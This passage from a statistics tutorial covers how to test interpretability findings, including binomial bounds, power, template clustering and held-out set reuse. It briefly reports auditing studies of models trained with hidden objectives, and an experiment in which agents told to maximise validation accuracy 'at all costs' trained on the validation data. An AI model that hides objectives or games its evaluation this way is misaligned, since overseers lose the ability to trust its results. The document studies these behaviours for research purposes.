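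On a small test set, rules based on the Jeffreys or Wilson bound can pass a probe more often than the nominal 5 percent error rate allows. For a score of 20 out of 20, the one-sided 95 percent Jeffreys lower bound is about 0.91, so a Jeffreys rule would pass that score at a bar of 0.90. But a probe whose true accuracy is exactly 0.90 gets 20 out of 20 in 12 percent of tests. The Wilson bound for the same score is 0.881, and at a bar of 0.88 the Wilson rule would give a false pass about 8 percent of the time. The Clopper–Pearson bound, 0.861, is below both bars. Wilson is reasonable for describing a probe's apparent accuracy, and *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) uses it to report the sensitivity and specificity of language models that triage medical messages. For a pass-or-fail verdict, the wider Clopper–Pearson interval is justified because it guarantees a false pass rate of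 at most 5 percent.

### What a perfect score proves

When all n trials succeed, the sum in the binomial formula has only one term, pⁿ. Setting it equal to 0.05 gives the one-sided lower bound

L = 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 out of 20, this is the 0.861 above, so a perfect score on twenty examples is compatible with a method that gets nearly one in seven wrong. *Why Didn't It Check?* reports several results of 33 out of 33, for which the bound is 0.913, and cautions that they do not prove universal success.

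The formula also works in reverse. To show that the true rate is above a bar b without a single error, a researcher needs enough trials for bⁿ to fall below 0.05. Each error she is willing to allow makes the test longer:

| Bar | No errors | One error | Two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 14 trials | 22 | 30 |
| 0.90 | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 0.95 | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 0.99 | 299 | 473 | 628 |

Before the test, a researcher has to choose the number of trials and how many errors to allow. If she plans on 14 trials with no errors allowed, sees one error and then extends the test to 22 trials, her false-pass rate at a bar of 0.80 rises from 4 percent to 7 percent.

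The same arithmetic covers claims that something never happens. If a researcher switches off a component in n prompts and sees no side effects, the 95% upper bound on the rate of side effects is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This is close to 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996. For 20 prompts, the approximation is 0.15 and the exact bound is 0.139. For 100 prompts, they are 0.030 and 0.0295. Even if 300 prompts show no side effects, the upper bound is still about 1 prompt in 100.

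A related calculation gives the number of random inputs a researcher needs to test to see a finding at its worst. The chance that n random inputs all miss the worst 1 percent is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5 percent at n = 299. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), a workshop paper, proves a more general version of this result and includes a table that gives 59 inputs for the worst 5 percent.

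Researchers had mostly judged circuits by average performance, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso estimated percentiles as well. They took three published circuits, patched everything outside each one, and measured the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the full model's. For each task they combined 1,000 original inputs with 1,000 altered ones, which made a million pairs. Because the pairs share inputs and are not independent, they treated them as 1,000 samples when calculating confidence bounds for the percentiles.

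For the circuit that completes the John-and-Mary sentence, the average divergence was 5.15, the 99th percentile 9.25 and the worst case 14.64. The worst inputs often had one person giving the other a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. A circuit that completes phrases such as "the war lasted from 1732 to 17…" with a later year did much better. Its most likely answer matched the full model's even in its ten worst cases.

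A sample of 299 inputs will probably include at least one of the worst 1 percent, but others in that 1 percent may be far worse. A sample of this size would miss a failure that affects 1 input in 1,000 about three times out of four. The inputs also have to come from the population the claim covers. The John-and-Mary data contained only eight possible gifts, and the circuit may do badly on others.

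### Two kinds of error with 20 examples

With 20 examples and a bar of 0.80, a researcher might pass a method that gets at least 16 right, or she might require the lower bound to be above 0.80. The second rule takes a perfect score, because the bound for 19 out of 20 is only 0.784. The chance of passing depends on the method's true accuracy:

| True accuracy | At least 16 of 20 correct | Lower bound above 0.80 |
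|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 24 percent | 0.1 percent |
| 0.80 | 63 percent | 1 percent |
| 0.90 | 96 percent | 12 percent |
| 0.95 | over 99 percent | 36 percent |

The first rule passes about a quarter of methods whose true accuracy is ten points below the bar. The second almost never passes such methods, but it rejects nearly two thirds of methods with a true accuracy of 0.95. No other cut-off fixes this, because twenty examples are too few to distinguish 0.80 from 0.95 reliably. Lowering the second rule's cut-off from 20 to 19 would raise the power at 0.95 from 36 to 74 percent, but a method exactly at the bar would then pass 7 percent of the time, above the permitted 5 percent.

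### Choosing the number of examples

To plan a test, the researcher first chooses the true accuracy she wants to detect. For each test size n, she finds the smallest passing score and computes the chance that a method with that accuracy reaches it. She then takes the smallest n that gives the power she wants, conventionally 80 percent.

Suppose the bar is 0.80 and a researcher hopes the probe's true accuracy is 0.90. With 82 statements, the smallest passing score is 72. A probe with a true accuracy of 0.80 reaches that score 4.6 percent of the time, and a probe at 0.90 reaches it 80.6 percent of the time. This is the smallest test set that keeps the false-pass rate below 5 percent and the power at or above 80 percent. With 83 statements, the passing score rises to 73 and the power falls to 79.5 percent. Adding a statement can reduce the power because the passing score moves in whole steps,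 which is also why Wald coverage fluctuates with sample size. Exact values are therefore worth checking for sample sizes near the one a formula gives.

The usual formula for a first guess comes from the normal approximation:

n ≈ [(1.645 √(b(1 − b)) + 0.84 √(p(1 − p))) / (p − b)]²

Here b is the bar, p is the hoped-for accuracy, 1.645 corresponds to a one-sided 5 percent error level, and 0.84 corresponds to 80 percent power. In the example, the formula gives n = 83. n depends mostly on the difference p − b, and halving that difference roughly quadruples n. If the true accuracy is 0.95, the test needs 30 statements, with 28 correct to pass. If it is 0.85, the test needs about 370.

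A power calculation assumes an accuracy for the method, and an optimistic assumption makes a small test look adequate. A researcher who expects an accuracy of 0.95 and plans for 30 statements has 81 percent power if she is right. If the true accuracy is 0.90, which is still well above the bar, her power is 41 percent.

Some studies instead choose n to make the interval narrow. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), which also registered pass and fail thresholds in advance, uses n ≥ 0.96/ε² for a 95 percent interval that extends ε either side of the estimate. This requires 96 trials for an ε of ten percentage points and 384 for five. The rule assumes a true rate of one half, where uncertainty is greatest, so it is safe when the researcher has no idea what rate to expect, but it doesn't give the probability of passing the test.

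A registration can state a test's power in one sentence, but the sentence must include the effect size because power depends on it. Li (2026), in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, registered four criteria before running any model on the 1,218 test prompts. For one criterion, the plan gives 80 percent power to detect a true improvement of 0.0787 in log loss, a score that penalises misplaced confidence.

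### Why "inconclusive" needs its own verdict

A researcher passes a finding if the lower bound is above the bar. Otherwise, she uses the upper bound to distinguish a finding that is below the bar from a test that was too small to tell. She records a failure if the upper bound is also below the bar, since even the highest accuracy compatible with the data is then too low. If the bar lies between the two bounds, she records an inconclusive result.

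| Verdict at a bar of 0.80 | 20 examples | 82 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 20 correct | 72 or more |
| Inconclusive | 13 to 19 | 59 to 71 |
| Failed | 12 or fewer | 58 or fewer |

With 20 examples, a method with a true accuracy of 0.90 gets an inconclusive result 88 percent of the time, and a method with a true accuracy of 0.70 gets one 77 percent of the time. If the plan allowed only two verdicts, the researcher would have to either call these results failures, in which case the better method would usually fail, or call them "not refuted" and carry on as if they had passed. With 82 examples, the method at 0.90 gets an inconclusive result only 19 percent of the time. A method exactly at the bar should get an inconclusive result, and nearly always will at any sample size.

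In *AgentAssay*, a technical report on testing AI agents, Bhardwaj (2026), an independent researcher working alone, argues for the same three verdicts. An agent can behave differently each time it runs, so one failure may be noise and one success may be luck. When there are too few runs to tell, Bhardwaj says, the verdict should be that more evidence is needed. He estimates that detecting a ten-point drop in an agent's success rate with 90 percent power takes about 100 runs per scenario, which can cost over a thousand dollars for complex agents.

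An inconclusive verdict reflects the test as well as the finding, and a researcher can often predict it. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which checks whether published claims about compressed models rested on large enough evaluations, says that falling short of the required size describes how an evaluation was planned, not what its result means. A researcher with 20 labelled examples and a bar of 0.80 can use a power calculation to see, before running anything, that her test is likely to be inconclusive. She can then collect more examples, make a weaker claim or describe the work as exploratory.

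### Two methods scored on the same examples

Many interpretability findings claim that one method beats another, such as a probe beating a word-only classifier or a circuit beating a random set of components. When both methods are tested on the same examples, the researcher should not compare them by checking whether their separate confidence intervals overlap. That check treats the two scores as independent, although both methods tend to fail on the same examples.

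The probe's earlier comparison with the word classifier used an exact test on the discordant examples, those that only one method gets right. Suppose there are D of them and the first method wins b. If the two methods are equally good, each discordant example is a fair coin toss, and the chance of b or more wins is

P = Σ C(D, j) / 2ᴰ, summed over j = b, …, D

This is the exact version of McNemar's test, which uses the binomial tail again, with p = ½. The probe's 27 wins in 40 give P = 1.9 percent.

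To pass a one-sided test at the 5 percent level, a comparison between two methods needs at least five disagreements, even if the same method is right every time, since 1/2⁵ is about 3 percent. With only four disagreements, it cannot pass even on a test set of 10,000 statements. The earlier power figure for the probe's comparison assumed 40 disagreements, which requires a test set of 200 statements if the methods disagree on a fifth of them, or 800 if they disagree on a twentieth.

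A win rate above one half shows that one method is better but not by how much. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) calculates the margin as (2q − 1)d, where q is the share of disagreements that a method wins and d is how often the methods disagree, and bounds it by combining Clopper–Pearson lower bounds on q and d. With a 2.5 percent error allowed for each bound, the probe's 27 wins in 40 disagreements give a lower bound of 0.509 for q, and 40 disagreements in 200 examples give 0.147 for d. The resulting lower bound on the margin is only 0.3 percentage points. The earlier lower bound of about 2 points relied on a normal approximation. The combined bound is cautious because it assumes that q and d are both at their lower limits. A researcher who wants to claim a margin of several points will probably need far more than 200 examples.

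Statisticians disagree about the exact McNemar test as they do about Clopper–Pearson. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared five versions of the test across 9,595 scenarios with a nominal error rate of 5 percent. The exact test's real error rate was barely above 3 percent even with 100 pairs, which reduces its power. They recommend a mid-p version, which counts half the probability of the observed result in each tail. Its error rate isn't guaranteed to stay within 5 percent, but it did in all of their scenarios. To detect a difference of 25 points with 80 percent power, the exact test needed 49 pairs on average and the mid-p test 43.

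An example from Fagerland and colleagues shows why the plan has to name the version of the test. In a study of 21 children before and after a stem-cell transplant, the status of eight changed, seven for the worse and one for the better. The two-sided exact test gives p = 0.070, the mid-p test gives 0.039, and a one-sided exact test gives 0.035. A researcher who chose among them after seeing the data could report the change as significant or not significant at the 0.05 level, and cite a textbook in either case. The continuity-corrected version, which *Interpretability without actionability* uses to compare interventions on its models, gives 0.077. Fagerland and colleagues found that version about as conservative as the two-sided exact test, but without the exact test's guarantee, and they recommend neither test.

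A test that finds no difference between two methods may just have been too small, so that result alone doesn't show they are equally good. That claim requires the whole interval for the difference to lie inside a margin chosen beforehand. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* uses a margin of 2 percentage points and notes that the required sample grows with the rate of disagreement. If the methods are truly equal, the 90 percent interval extends about 1.645√(d/n) either side of zero, where d is the rate of disagreement and n is the number of examples. Keeping the interval within 2 points takes about 340 examples if the methods disagree on 5 percent of them and about 1,350 if they disagree on 20 percent. These figures assume an observed difference of exactly zero, so a test with adequate power needs more examples.

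### Three teams out of four

In 2025, Anthropic held an auditing game in which four teams investigated a language model trained to have a hidden objective. Reportedly, three of the teams found the objective, some with the help of sparse autoencoders. People often cite the result as an example of useful interpretability. The 95 percent Clopper–Pearson interval for a success rate of 3 out of 4 is 0.19 to 0.99.

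If each team had only an even chance of success, three or more of the four would still succeed 31 percent of the time. Even four out of four gives a one-sided lower bound of 0.47, so no outcome of this game could have shown that such teams succeed more often than not. The interval also assumes that all four teams were equally likely to succeed, which is doubtful if they differed in skill or in their access to the model. The game also used only one model. It is good evidence that an audit of this kind can work, because one success is enough to show that, but it provides very little evidence about how often such audits succeed.

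Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used a much larger sample than earlier work in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users or secretly favouring a country. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each of several sets of tools, and a run succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right. The agent identified deference to users in 17 of 64 runs with ordinary chat access, and in 41 of 64 when it could also read transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor. The intervals for these success rates are 0.16 to 0.39 and 0.51 to 0.76, so the difference appears decisive.

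But the 64 runs are 16 runs on each of only four models. The number of trials is 64 when estimating whether Petri's transcripts help with these four models, but closer to four when estimating whether they would help with a fifth model that defers to users. The interval for that second estimate is nearly as wide as the one for the auditing game. The agent found a different behaviour, a concern for animal welfare, less often with the transcripts (37 of 64 runs) than without them (60 of 64).

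The benchmark also tested tools that look inside the model. Sheshadri and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model. The activation oracle, a model that describes another model's activations in words, was one of the two strongest internal tools. It beat ordinary chat access on 8 of the 14 behaviours. If we treat each behaviour as one trial and assume no ties, a tool that made no difference would do at least that well 40 percent of the time.

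## Building a held-out set and limiting how often it is used

The binomial bound assumes that trials are independent, that each has the same chance of success, and that nothing about the test examples has influenced the method being tested. Interpretability data often violates at least one of these assumptions.

The bound's requirement of an equal chance of success is the easiest to meet. In the earlier example, the probe labelled 91 percent of plain statements and 57 percent of negated ones correctly. The bound still holds, because a statement drawn at random from the population has a single overall chance of success, which is 74 percent if half the population is negated. The score becomes misleading when the test set has a different mix from the population. On a test set with nine plain statements for every negated one, the same probe would score about 88 percent.

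### Prompts from the same template

Researchers often produce prompts by putting different names and objects into a few templates. A probe that fails on one version of a template will probably fail on others. The intraclass correlation ρ measures this tendency. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the share of the total variance that lies between groups rather than within them. It is 0 if prompts from one template are no more alike than any others, and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. With m prompts per template, clustering multiplies the variance of the score by the design effect:

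DEFF = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The n prompts then provide as much information as n/DEFF independent prompts, where DEFF is the design effect. For 100 prompts, five from each of 20 templates, with a within-template correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the effective sample size is about 33.

Prompts that share templates may not be independent, and this can change a verdict. If 90 of 100 independent prompts succeed, the one-sided 95 percent lower bound on the success rate is 0.836, which passes a threshold of 0.80. If shared templates reduce the effective sample size to 33, a similar success rate (30 of 33) gives a lower bound of only 0.78, which fails. If the researcher ignores the templates and still requires 87 successes out of 100, a probe whose true success rate is exactly 0.80 will pass roughly 18 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

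Writing more prompts from the same templates hardly helps. A thousand prompts from these 20 templates would be the equivalent of about 39 independent ones, and the limit is 20/ρ, or 40. Adding 20 new templates with five prompts each would instead raise the number of independent prompts to 67.

Measured correlations vary widely. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule. The correlation within a rule averaged 0.90 across 30 models, so the whole benchmark provides only as much information as about 130 independent questions. For a model scoring 75 percent, the 95 percent interval widens from ±1.2 to ±7.5 percentage points. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), four models answered 120 prompts five times each. The correlation between responses to the same prompt was 0.258, so the 2,400 responses provide as much information as 407 independent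 ones. That correction applies to comparisons between prompts. When researchers compare models that all answered the same prompts, the grouping makes the comparison more precise.

Tokens from one text are usually less alike, but there are many more of them. If a researcher tests a feature on 10,000 tokens from 50 texts, even a correlation of 0.05 within texts gives a design effect of about 11 and an effective sample of about 900 tokens. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) found that, for sentences from 946 documents, sampling whole documents instead of separate sentences reduced the effective sample size by a factor of 1.6 to 3.1, depending on the cut-off.

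The design effect describes a variance, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) warns that putting an effective sample size into a binomial formula is only a heuristic. The 0.78 above is therefore an estimate and does not carry the guarantee of a Clopper–Pearson bound.

### Counting each family once

The guarantee holds again if the researcher counts templates instead of prompts. Before the test, she can pick one prompt at random from each template and ignore the others. Or she can count a template as a success only if the probe gets all its prompts right, which tests a stricter claim. Either way she has 20 trials, and with the bar at 0.80, the probe must succeed on all 20.

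The unit of analysis also limits what a researcher can conclude. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported a harmful response on 4 of 328 prompts. The exact 95 percent confidence interval is 0.33 to 3.09 percent of prompts. Readers can infer little from it about the share of responses that are harmful, because the model card didn't report that count. On one of the four prompts, the model misbehaved in about half of its sampled responses.

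*Why Didn't It Check?*, by the independent researcher Justin Bronder, gives bounds for both ways of counting. It tests a model's behaviour, not its internals, but the statistical problem is the same. Bronder gave Qwen3-32B small tables, each missing a decisive entry, and a tool that could supply it. The model responded to each of 256 prompt templates twice, with different random seeds. In 33 of the 512 responses, it gave a definite answer without checking.

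Bronder then restarted the model from the exact point where it had given each of those answers. The model withdrew the answer in all 33 cases when the tool supplied an entry that undermined it, and in none when the tool sent an uninformative reply of the same length.

The 33 cases came from 31 templates, so two templates appear twice. Counting each template once gives 31 out of 31 and lowers the lower bound only from 0.9132 to 0.9079. Repeated templates also have little effect on the full set of 512 responses. The counts imply a correlation of about 0.06 between two responses to the same template, so the full set is equivalent to about 483 independent responses.

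Bronder also ran each case with an entry that supported the answer, and the model kept its answer every time. Bronder treats the 66 correct outcomes as 33 pairs when computing bounds. Counting them separately would have raised the lower bound to 0.956. All the templates belong to two families of artificial tasks, so the bound does not apply to a third family, and Bronder limits the conclusions to the setup tested.

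### Near-copies in the training data

A held-out example is of little use if the training data contains a near-copy of it. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes a dataset of paired examples with nearly identical text and opposite labels. When a random split divided pairs between the training and test sets, a probe at layer 8 scored 24 percent, far below chance. It had apparently learned to recognise the text and gave the copy the label of the original. Keeping the pairs together raised the score to 56 percent. Leakage usually inflates a probe's score, but here it lowered the score and would have led a researcher to discard a layer for the wrong reason.

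The remedy is to keep related examples together when splitting the data. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) built its sentences from 340 contexts, such as a profession in a particular sentence frame. It put each context entirely in training or testing, and never separated two sentences that differed only in a word such as "man" or "woman".

Keeping related items on the same side of the split sometimes makes little difference. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) tested probes that detect errors in a model's reasoning, and grouping by problem and template changed their scores by at most 0.003. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026), 5 of 400 items were repeats, and keeping the copies together moved the score from 0.994 to 0.993. The only way to know whether grouping matters is to run the grouped version, which takes little extra work.

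A claim about a general concept needs to be tested on kinds of examples that were not in the training data. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* also trained its probes on four types of error and tested them on a fifth, which they still detected. If the researcher's probe is meant to recognise truth on any topic, she needs to keep whole topics out of training.

### Choosing a layer on the test data

The test data can also influence the method through the researcher's choices. Suppose 32 layers all have a true accuracy of 85 percent, and the researcher picks the one that scores best on 200 statements. If the layers' errors were independent, its score would be about 5 points too high on average. The inflation is smaller in practice because neighbouring layers make many of the same errors, and it shrinks as the test set grows.

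*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) measured how much choosing a layer on the test data inflates scores in networks that read brain signals. Choosing the layer on separate validation data instead lowered the best score by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In 9 of 36 comparisons, an intermediate layer appeared to beat the network's output when chosen on the test data but did worse than the output when chosen on the validation data. For language models, *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) found average inflation of only 0.001 to 0.019 per task, with twelve layers to choose from.

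When data is scarce, researchers can use nested cross-validation, which repeatedly splits the data and chooses the layer using only the training portion of each split. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) did this with 50 splits. Layer 30 was chosen in 16 splits, layer 29 in 13 and layer 33 in 8. Because the chosen layer varied, the resulting score measures the whole procedure of choosing a layer and training a probe, rather than layer 30 alone.

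*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that nested and ordinary cross-validation gave nearly the same scores, and concludes that its choices did not inflate them. But its ordinary version used a fixed number of dimensions instead of picking the best-scoring number, so the comparison mostly left out the selection step that causes inflation.

### Stopping when the result looks good

Even with independent examples and a frozen probe, the bound fails if the researcher watches the results and stops collecting once the probe passes, because the 5 percent error rate applies to a single check at a sample size chosen beforehand. In the earlier calculation, one extension from 14 statements to 22 after an error raised the false-pass rate from 4 to 7 percent. If the researcher checks after every statement and stops as soon as the exact lower bound is above 0.80, a probe with a true accuracy of exactly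 0.80 passes by the fiftieth statement about 12 percent of the time, and it will eventually pass if she keeps collecting indefinitely.

The simplest protection is a fixed sample size. Bronder planned all 512 responses before collecting any, and added none when unsupported answers turned out to be rare.

### Confidence sequences

A researcher who wants to check her results as the data come in can use a confidence sequence. This is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with at least a 95 percent chance that they all contain the true value. She can then check whenever she likes and stop for any reason.

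One way to build a confidence sequence is to divide the permitted error δ among all possible looks. The look after n trials gets

δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²)

and these shares add up to δ. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any score between 0 and 1, then gives an interval that extends either side of the observed average by

bₙ = √(ln(2/δₙ)/(2n))

This is safe but wastes data. After 2,000 trials with δ = 0.05, the interval extends 0.070 on either side, compared with 0.030 for a Hoeffding interval with a fixed sample size. A probe that never made a mistake would need 183 statements to show an accuracy above 0.80, compared with 17 using an exact two-sided interval with a fixed sample size.

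A more efficient method uses bets. Suppose someone claims that the true average is m. A sceptic starts with one unit of money and, before each trial, bets on whether the score Y will be above or below m. After n trials, the sceptic has

Kₙ(m) = (1 + λ₁(Y₁ − m)) × … × (1 + λₙ(Yₙ − m))

where each λ is the size and direction of a bet, chosen using only earlier trials. If m is correct, the bets are fair, and the chance that the sceptic's money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The researcher rules out every m for which it does. The values that remain form the interval, which narrows quickly when the scores vary little.

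### Certified Interventional Fidelity

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, a preprint by a single author, applied both kinds of confidence sequence to patching and other interventions. The method starts by defining the quantity to be estimated:

θ = E[Y(X, I)]

Here X is an input and I is an intervention, each drawn from a stated distribution, and Y is a score between 0 and 1. A result for θ applies only to inputs and interventions from those distributions.

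The main language-model experiment used circuits in GPT-2 Small, the model in which researchers found the John-and-Mary circuit. Asiaee ran the model on an altered prompt and copied in the circuit's activations from the original prompt. The score was the share of the original behaviour that this restored:

Δ = (g_patched − g_altered)/(g_original − g_altered)

where g measures how strongly the model prefers the correct name to the other one. Asiaee counted values below 0 as 0 and values above 1 as 1. The betting method gave these results:

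| Heads in the circuit | Prompts needed to show a recovery of at least 0.90 | Prompts needed to show at least 0.95 | Average recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 110 | 840 | 0.964 |
| 7 | 118 | 1,545 | 0.959 |
| 9 | 104 | 413 | 0.970 |
| 11 | 104 | 369 | 0.971 |
| 13 | 102 | 357 | 0.972 |

With the Hoeffding sequence, the 13-head circuit needed 1,875 prompts to show a recovery of at least 0.90, and no circuit reached 0.95 within the limit of 2,000. After 2,000 prompts, the betting intervals extended about 0.005 on either side of the average.

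The narrow intervals show that average recovery is high, but not that each circuit explains the behaviour. The three heads in the smallest circuit copy the correct name into the output, so restoring their original activations may mostly restore an answer that other components worked out. A circuit with high average recovery can also fail badly on particular prompts, as uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found for the published circuit on this task.

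Asiaee's method also lets a researcher concentrate on interventions that she suspects will fail. She draws from a mixture, for example 70 percent from the stated distribution and 30 percent from the suspected failures. A plain average of the results would make the explanation look worse than it is, so she weights each result by the intervention's probability under the stated distribution divided by its probability under the mixture. The weighted average still estimates the original θ. No weight in this example can exceed 1/0.7, or about 1.43, so no single result can dominate.

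This made the test flexible but not faster. Asiaee tried it on compressed versions of a small network that reads handwritten digits. Showing that one version had a fidelity of at least 0.90 took 131 trials with the weighted method and 64 with ordinary random sampling. Showing that a poor version had a fidelity below 0.70 took a median of 88 trials with random sampling and 118 with a sampler that learned from earlier failures. Asiaee concludes that this sampler helps with finding failures, and it did beat random sampling on three of the five random seeds, but five seeds are too few to settle the question.

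With the betting method, checking the result after every trial seems to require only modestly more trials. An uncompressed copy of the digit network, which cannot disagree with the original, needed 64 trials to show a fidelity of at least 0.90, while an exact two-sided test with a fixed sample size would need 36. Part of the difference comes from a cap on the size of each bet, which makes it impossible to reach 0.90 in fewer than 62 trials.

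Asiaee also tested the guarantee by checking the interval after every ten samples and stopping as soon as it excluded a chosen value. Across this and two other sampling schemes, with 500 runs per setting, the betting intervals contained the true value in 93 to 100 percent of runs, always at or above the guaranteed level.

Asiaee points out that the method cannot establish whether a metric captures the mechanism of interest. Fidelity also depends heavily on the choice of intervention distribution. One compressed digit network had a fidelity of 0.990 when each internal unit had a 10 percent chance of being swapped, and 0.689 when the chance was 50 percent.

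### How a test set wears out

Confidence sequences let a researcher check one fixed claim repeatedly as new data arrive, but they do not protect her if she keeps revising the claim and testing it on the same data.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) uses random data to show how reusing a held-out set can produce a false result. The paper simulates 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by a coin toss. A simulated analyst kept only the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. It scored over 63 percent on the held-out set, although the true accuracy of any classifier was 50 percent. With 10,000 examples, an ordinary confidence interval would extend about one point either side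 of 63 percent, so it would have wrongly excluded the true accuracy.

Thresholdout puts a program between the analyst and the held-out set. When the analyst requests a score, the program compares the training and held-out values. If they are close, it returns the training value, which reveals almost nothing new about the held-out data. If they differ, it returns the held-out value with random noise and deducts one from a fixed budget, and it stops returning scores when the budget runs out. The number of requests can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, provided that few of them reveal overfitting.

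In the random-number experiment, Thresholdout prevented the false result, but Dwork and colleagues used looser settings than their proof requires. With the proof's constants, answering ten questions to within 5 points, with a budget of one and a 5 percent chance of error, takes about four million held-out examples, so a researcher with 200 labelled statements gets no guarantee. Dwork and colleagues say these constants are not meant for direct use.

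In practice, heavy reuse has harmed machine-learning benchmarks less than this theory suggests. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) mentions one likely reason: models trained on the same benchmark make similar predictions, so they have less chance to fit its noise. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) propose another, that successful strategies are simple enough to describe in a few words. Roth also co-wrote the 2015 paper.

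In one experiment, Claude agents developed models on eight datasets, using a validation set for feedback for up to several hundred rounds. Validation scores stayed close to scores on data the agents never saw. A second agent, given only the training data and a 32-token description of the strategy, matched the first at 38 of 41 checkpoints. Restricting the feedback to one bit, whether a model had beaten the previous best, did not hurt performance.

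The results changed when Bertran and colleagues gave the agents direct access to the validation examples and told them to maximise validation accuracy "at all costs". At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was then more than 10 percent better than the result on unseen data. Some agents had trained on the validation examples.

These findings are only partly reassuring for interpretability researchers, because the validation sets for the classification tasks had 5,000 to 50,000 examples. With 5,000 examples, 50 submissions and up to seven improvements, the simplest bound for one-bit feedback allows an error of 2.4 points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the last. With 200 examples, it allows about 12 and 23 points.

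*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* studies agents that repeatedly modify themselves and keep a change if it does better on a fixed benchmark. A useless change can be accepted because it was the luckiest of several candidates, because there were many rounds, or because earlier feedback had shaped it to fit the benchmark. With the paper's method, REUSE, the agent learns only which change was accepted, if any. Each possible history of decisions determines the next set of candidates, so REUSE can divide the 5 percent error among all possible histories.

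The standard of proof therefore rises as the search continues. Suppose an agent proposes eight changes per round, and half of the available error is assigned to the test for accepting a change. In the first round, a change could pass by beating the current system in 11 cases and losing in none. In round 50, after three accepted changes, it would need 48 wins and no losses.

In an experiment with 2,000 evaluation examples, accepting whichever change looked best led to 75 false improvements over 30 runs, nearly a fifth of all accepted changes. REUSE accepted no false improvements and achieved almost the same total gain, 7.02 points against 7.04. A simpler correction, which divided the allowed error rate equally among all 1,600 possible comparisons, also accepted no false improvements but gained only 2.35 points. With 10,000 examples, the two corrections performed similarly, with REUSE gaining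 7.19 points and the simpler correction 6.90. REUSE's practical advantage in this experiment was mostly its greater statistical power on the smaller set, although the simpler correction also has no guarantee against adaptive reuse.

### Opening the set once, paying for each query, or drawing fresh data

Opening a test set only once is the easiest policy to explain, and it lets the researcher use the full 5 percent significance level for a single test. *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026), a study of what networks learn about fluid flow, opened each of its held-out sets once with a frozen script. For the code-sealed sets, the script ran only if the researchers had committed the plan and left it unchanged. In *The Calibration Floor* (2026), the researchers kept the held-out labels encrypted until they had frozen their choices, which they described as a safeguard against their own temptation to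 look.

A sealed set protects only the claim tested on it. In *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026), a program verified the files and settings without opening the sealed data, and the test then ran once. But the researchers had chosen the case to test partly because one of two interventions did better on it in development. They acknowledge that the sealed result does not establish which intervention is better in general.

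Tightening the error level to allow for repeated queries makes sense when labelled examples are scarce. Suppose a researcher has 240 independent statements and wants to test up to three versions of her probe. If she learns only that a version failed, and stops at the first pass, only one history of results can lead to each new version. She can therefore test every version on all 240 statements at an error level of 5 percent divided by three, or about 1.7 percent. To show accuracy above 0.80 at that level, a probe must classify at least 206 statements correctly, which a probe with a true accuracy of 0.90 does about 98 percent of the time.

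If she instead divides the statements into three fresh sets of 80 and uses the same error level, the passing score is 72, and that probe reaches it only 59 percent of the time. But fresh sets let her study every mistake before building the next version. With a reused set, she must not see the score or learn which statements the probe got wrong. Even telling her whether a version failed or was inconclusive increases the number of possible sequences of results, so for three attempts she must divide the 5 percent by seven.

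Fresh data is the better choice when examples are easy to produce. *HydroJEV* (2026), which detects cyber-attacks on simulated water networks, generated new sealed data for each round and used the old sets only for development. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) froze its question-answering system and ran it once on two external test sets, where its main hypothesis held on one and failed on the other. It used new tests for later versions of the system. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) proposes something similar for a whole field, with developers submitting frozen models before the organisers reveal the problems.

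An interpretability researcher can often generate thousands of new prompts in seconds, but prompts from templates she has already studied don't make a fresh held-out set, because a probe that has adapted to those templates will do just as well on the new prompts. She needs new templates, which people usually have to write.

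## Baselines and searches over many candidates

If nine tenths of the statements in a test set are true, a program that always answers "true" scores 90 percent. A probe with the same score would pass a threshold of 80 percent on a clean held-out set of reasonable size, but the researcher would have learned nothing about the network. Passing the threshold is evidence for a claimed structure only if the test would probably have failed without that structure. The researcher can check this by running the same test where the structure is absent. The result is a null baseline, which the finding has to beat.

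### What each baseline rules out

Each baseline excludes one rival explanation, so a finding usually needs several of them.

| Baseline | What the researcher does | Rival explanation it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | Always gives the most common label | The labels are unbalanced |
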